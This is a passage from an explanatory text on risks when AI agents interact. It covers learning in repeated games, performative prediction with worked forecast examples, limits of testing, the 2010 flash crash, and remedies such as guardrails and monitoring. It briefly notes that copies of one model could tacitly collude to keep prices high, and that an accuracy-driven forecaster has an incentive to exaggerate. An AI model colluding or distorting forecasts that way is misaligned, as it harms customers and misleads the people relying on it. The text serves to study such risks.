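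In a 1996 draft, Nachbar uses the game of matching pennies to illustrate the problem. Ada and Ben each believe that the other is using one of three strategies, and consider all three possible: always heads, always tails, or a fair coin toss every round. None of the three is a best reply to these beliefs, because none uses what a player learns during the game. One best reply for Ada is to play either side in the first round and then copy Ben's first move in every later round. One for Ben is to play either side in the first round and then the opposite of Ada's first move in every later round. Neither of these strategies is among the three that the other player considers possible.

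Suppose both start with heads. Ada then plays heads forever and Ben plays tails forever, so she loses every round after the first. She has seen Ben play heads once and then tails, which rules out both fixed strategies, so she is certain he is tossing a coin. Against a coin toss, heads is as good as tails, so she has no reason to switch. Anyone watching would soon notice the pattern, but Ada can't learn it because none of the strategies she considers possible would produce it.

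Adding the two new strategies to the list doesn't solve the problem, because the best reply to the longer list is a more complicated strategy that it also leaves out. A list of every conceivable strategy also fails, because for any method of prediction, some strategy does the opposite of what the method rates as more likely. Nachbar's theorem covers lists that treat both players alike and include trivial variants of the strategies on them. It shows that varied beliefs don't guarantee successful learning, but it doesn't show that learning must fail.

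Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that players only need to be able to learn optimal play, not every strategy on the list. Under this weaker requirement, learning can lead to equilibrium in an important class of games, including coordination games, in which players gain by fitting their choices together. This result is more encouraging for two controllers owned by one telecom operator than for a buyer who inspects and a seller who may cheat.

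### When nobody knows the other's payoffs

In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) reached a negative result without restricting the players' beliefs or how they learn from each other's moves. The players are perfectly rational, but neither knows the other's exact payoffs.

Suppose Ben has been alternating between heads and tails, and Ada confidently predicts that he will play tails next. Being rational, she plays tails to match him. If Ben is a good predictor, he expects this and plays heads, so her prediction is wrong. Both can predict well only if at least one of them intends to choose at random. But a perfectly rational player chooses at random only when heads and tails have exactly the same expected value.

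With private payoffs, such a tie almost never happens. Say a win with heads is worth 1.00 to Ben, a win with tails is worth 1.02, and a loss is worth 0. He is indifferent only if he thinks the probability that Ada will play heads is exactly 1/2.02, or about 49.5%. His prediction comes from a finite record of past rounds, while his payoffs could have been any numbers within a range, so the probability of an exact tie is zero.

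Foster and Young extend the argument to players who plan ahead. Their result applies to games like matching pennies, in which one player's gain is nearly the other's loss and every equilibrium requires both to randomise. For almost all payoffs in these games, at least one player's predictions stay substantially wrong in a positive fraction of the rounds.

Over many rounds, the players may use heads and tails about as often as they would in equilibrium, even if they predict each other's moves badly. A firm that audited only these averages could wrongly conclude that its agent understood its opponent.

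These theorems are about ideal players. Language models are not perfectly rational, and they can randomise even when their options aren't exactly tied. Economists have also found simple trial-and-error rules that lead to equilibrium. But the theorems do show that a firm can't assume two agents will learn to predict each other just because both are sufficiently intelligent.

### A solution with a computational cost

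Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found a much larger set of strategies with a grain of truth, containing every strategy a computer program can follow and best replies to beliefs about the whole set. Their construction uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions such as whether a program will output 1 with a probability above 50%. The program may also consult the oracle, so some questions are about the effects of the oracle's own answers.

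This could create a paradox. A program could query the oracle about which of two outputs it is more likely to produce and then produce the other one, so any fixed answer would be wrong. The oracle avoids this by answering at random with equal probability. The program then produces both outputs equally often, and neither answer is wrong. In the same way, two agents can consult the oracle about each other without an endless regress.

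*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, 2025) found that the 2016 paper had not fully proved the result for Kalai and Lehrer's setting, and supplied a proof. It also explains why the earlier impossibility results don't apply. Nachbar's theorem requires every random strategy in the set to have a similar non-random one, but some random strategies in this set have none. Foster and Young's argument needs payoffs that can vary by any real number, which the new setting does not allow. The oracle can also influence the players' beliefs enough to make two moves exactly equal in value.

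Players who don't know the rules of the game can still fail to reach an equilibrium. In one example from Leike and colleagues, Ada plays heads, heads, tails over and over while Ben always plays heads, so she wins two rounds in three. Each could do better by changing strategy, but neither tries because each believes that any change would very probably end all their future winnings. With Thompson sampling, a player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, then picks again. This makes players experiment enough to approach an equilibrium.

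No program can calculate the oracle's answers outright. A program can produce estimates that eventually come close, but nobody can tell when an estimate is close enough, so an agent that has to quote a price by noon can't rely on them.

Even an exact solution would not guarantee a good outcome. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), points out that two such agents might not learn to cooperate, because always defecting can also be an equilibrium.

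Meulemans and colleagues build on this work with agents that predict their own actions as well as everyone else's. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will do. Two copies of one model might therefore cooperate even in a single round, although each would earn more by defecting whatever the other did. This could help copies that run four companies in a supply chain, but copies that run two raspberry processors could reach high prices by the same reasoning, without a threat or a message.

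### Forecasts that change what they forecast

An agent's own actions can also make its assumptions about the environment false, or make false ones look true. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if decisions based on it affect the outcome. In the paper's example, a bank estimates that a customer is likely to default, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank's records will then seem to confirm its estimate.

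Firms often deal with a changing environment by retraining their models on recent data. Retraining may lead to what Perdomo and colleagues call a performatively stable point, where the model is the best one for the data that its own use generates, so retraining it again would change nothing. Whether this happens depends on how strongly the outcome reacts to the model.

Suppose a service forecasts how many trucks will arrive at a warehouse between nine and ten each morning, and hauliers' agents avoid the mornings that look busy:

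trucks = 150 − 0.5 × forecast

The service uses each morning's count as its forecast for the next day. A forecast of 100 is stable, because 150 − 50 = 100. If the first forecast is 60, 120 trucks arrive. The next forecasts are 120, 90, 105 and 97.5, so the distance from 100 halves every day.

If the hauliers react three times as strongly, the same method fails:

trucks = 250 − 1.5 × forecast

A forecast of 100 is still stable, because it brings 100 trucks, but a service that starts from any other forecast moves away from it. A first forecast of 90 brings 115 trucks, so the next forecast is 115, followed by 77.5, about 134 and about 49. The swings grow by half every day until the formula would give a negative number of trucks. From then on, the warehouse is empty one morning and gets 250 trucks the next.

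Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss function, which measures the model's errors, has a suitable shape and small changes to the model have small enough effects on the data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) summarises the standard condition as low sensitivity of the data to the model, relative to the curvature of the loss. In the truck example, with squared errors, this means one extra truck in the forecast must change the actual number of trucks by less than one.

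A stable forecast is not always the most accurate one. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, a forecast pushes the outcome in the direction it predicts. With one choice of numbers, an event happens with this probability:

probability = 0.7 + 0.2 × (forecast − 0.5)

When the service issues the stable forecast of 75%, the event happens 75% of the time. A forecast of 83% is an exaggeration, because it raises the actual probability to only 77%. But it lowers the average squared error from 0.188 to 0.183, because an event is easier to predict when its probability is further from 50%. A service whose only objective is accuracy would therefore have a reason to exaggerate.

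### Several forecasters at once

Several services can create an instability that none would cause alone. Suppose three services forecast the number of trucks, and each has its own group of hauliers who react with the milder strength of 0.5:

trucks = 250 − 0.5 × (sum of the three forecasts)

If the three services start with the same forecast, this is the unstable case again. But if you tested any one service with the other two forecasts held fixed, it would settle down.

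Slower updates help. If each service moves only 40% of the way from its old forecast to the latest count, the three reach the stable forecast after one update. With n services, each update multiplies the error by

1 − 0.4 × (1 + 0.5n)

This is 0 for three services and −0.8 for seven, so the error shrinks. For nine it is −1.2, and the swings grow again.

*Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) proves a similar result for learners that forecast the same outcome, such as hedge funds whose trades move the prices they predict. Their forecasts stabilize if they update slowly enough relative to their combined influence on the outcome. But for any learning rate, a large enough combined influence can make the system chaotic, so that tiny initial differences lead to very different forecasts later. A firm can choose how fast its own model learns, but it may not know how many other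 firms are forecasting the same outcome.

### What a clean test record proves

A firm can also test its agent and count the failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for p at 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3 / n

After 1,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 300 failures in 100,000 contracts. The firm would need about 300,000 clean trials to lower that limit to one failure in 100,000.

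In Liang and Xu's study, 720 negotiations between copies of flagship models produced no failures, but that result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.4%. When flagships from different providers negotiated with each other, the observed failure rate was about 0.2%.

The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Repeating one scenario 1,000 times, as the reruns of the Beer Game did, measures how much results vary in that scenario but reveals little about others. Dishonest suppliers also won't choose their messages at random. If one message in a million makes an agent sign a bad contract, random tests will probably miss it, but a supplier that finds it can send it every time.

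The number of possible counterparties also makes testing difficult. If any of nine models could run each of the four companies in a supply chain, there are 9⁴ = 6,561 possible line-ups. Testing each one 1,000 times would take more than six million games. When a developer updates one model, old results may no longer hold for the 6,561 − 8⁴ = 2,465 line-ups that include it. A company might not know that it needs new tests, because its supplier can change models without telling anyone.

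*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) criticises developers for testing AI systems in isolation although the systems will soon interact. An essay from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, found no framework that required or enabled AI laboratories to test how their agents behave together. It proposes secure, neutral environments where models from different providers could interact. Researchers can already run such experiments with public models. But a firm's own instructions and data also affect how its agent behaves, and the firm may not want to share them with a rival.

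### The flash crash of 2010

Interactions between automated trading systems have already gone seriously wrong. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged, then regained much of the loss the same day. According to SIPRI, escalating interactions between high-frequency trading algorithms contributed to the crash, which lasted about 15 minutes and cost roughly $1 trillion. That figure is better read as a temporary fall in market value than as a permanent loss.

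A simplified example shows how trading programs can drive each other in this way. Suppose a fund's program sells shares equal to 10% of the previous minute's trading volume, on the assumption that heavy trading means plenty of buyers. If 10,000 shares trade in one minute, it sells 1,000 in the next. Other programs buy these shares and trade them rapidly among themselves, so volume rises to 20,000 although no long-term buyer has appeared. The fund's program then sells 2,000 shares, and the price falls further.

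All these programs work as their designers intended. Trading volume may have been a good guide to the number of buyers until other programs began reacting to the sales. The fund could have tested its program on years of recorded prices without discovering this problem, because recorded trades don't change in response to new ones.

### What each remedy removes and keeps

| Remedy | Assumption it removes or weakens | Assumption it keeps |
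|---|---|---|
| Restricted protocol | The agent can predict the others' strategies | The agent knows what its principal wants, and the others don't collude |
| Guardrail | The agent's judgement is always sound | Somebody chose the right limit |
| Monitoring | Conditions stay as they were at launch | Problems become visible in time, and the fallback works |
| Varied counterparties in tests | Other agents behave like the firm's own | Future counterparties resemble the tested ones |
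| Formal proof | No untested case within the model breaks the rule | The model matches the real system |

A restricted protocol is a good place to start because it removes the need for some assumptions, so the firm doesn't have to test them. In a strategy-proof auction, for example, an agent can bid its true value without reasoning about how other agents reason. The disadvantage is that the protocol also limits what agents can offer. An agent that can submit only a price can't offer to collect the goods.

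Guardrails limit the damage from any false assumption, and they complement tests. If tests cannot rule out up to 300 failures in 100,000 contracts, and a guardrail limits the loss on each contract to €500, the firm can expect to lose at most about €150,000. This calculation treats the failures as independent. If every contract relies on the same demand forecast, all of them could fail in the same week, and the firm could lose €50 million even with the limit on each contract. The firm therefore also needs a limit on its total losses.

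Guardrails at different firms can also interact. If many trading programs stop buying after the same fall in price, each protects its owner, but sellers lose their buyers when they most need to sell.

Monitoring is most useful when a failure looks different from normal operation. SIPRI describes "circuit breakers" that call for human intervention when an agent crosses certain thresholds. A person has little time to understand a crash that lasts 15 minutes, so it is safer for software to stop trading first and for a person to decide when to restart.

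Other failures look like normal operation. The bank's default forecasts match its records, and two pricing agents that keep a steady high price may never trigger an alarm. The bank could test whether its forecasts are causing defaults by offering the ordinary interest rate to a few randomly chosen applicants whom its model considers risky. If they default less often than similar customers who pay the high rate, the high rate is probably part of the cause. The experiment costs money if the applicants really are risky, but monitoring the forecasts' accuracy can't show whether they cause defaults.

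Hammond and colleagues recommend testing agents against diverse counterparties. A firm can't test thousands of combinations, so it should choose counterparties that differ in ways likely to matter, such as a copy of its own agent, a stubborn bargainer, a manipulative seller and a program that stops responding. These tests would expose many weaknesses that tests against copies of its own agent alone miss, but they can't cover a counterparty that learns from its dealings with the agent after launch.

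Formal proof is most practical for the ordinary code around an agent. Engineers could prove that a payment never exceeds the budget, or that a failed call never becomes an order of zero. Proving that a language model will negotiate well is much harder, because somebody would first have to define what counts as a good deal and describe every counterparty the model might meet. A proof also applies only where its premises hold. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, though correct, doesn't cover players whose beliefs lack a grain of truth, and writing an assumption into an assume-guarantee contract doesn't make it true.

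None of the five remedies does much to ensure that an agent acts as its principal wishes. An agent could still buy the second snowboard in a strategy-proof auction, within budget and on a monitored platform. A firm could require its agents to ask only before unusual purchases, but the agents would have to recognise which ones are unusual.
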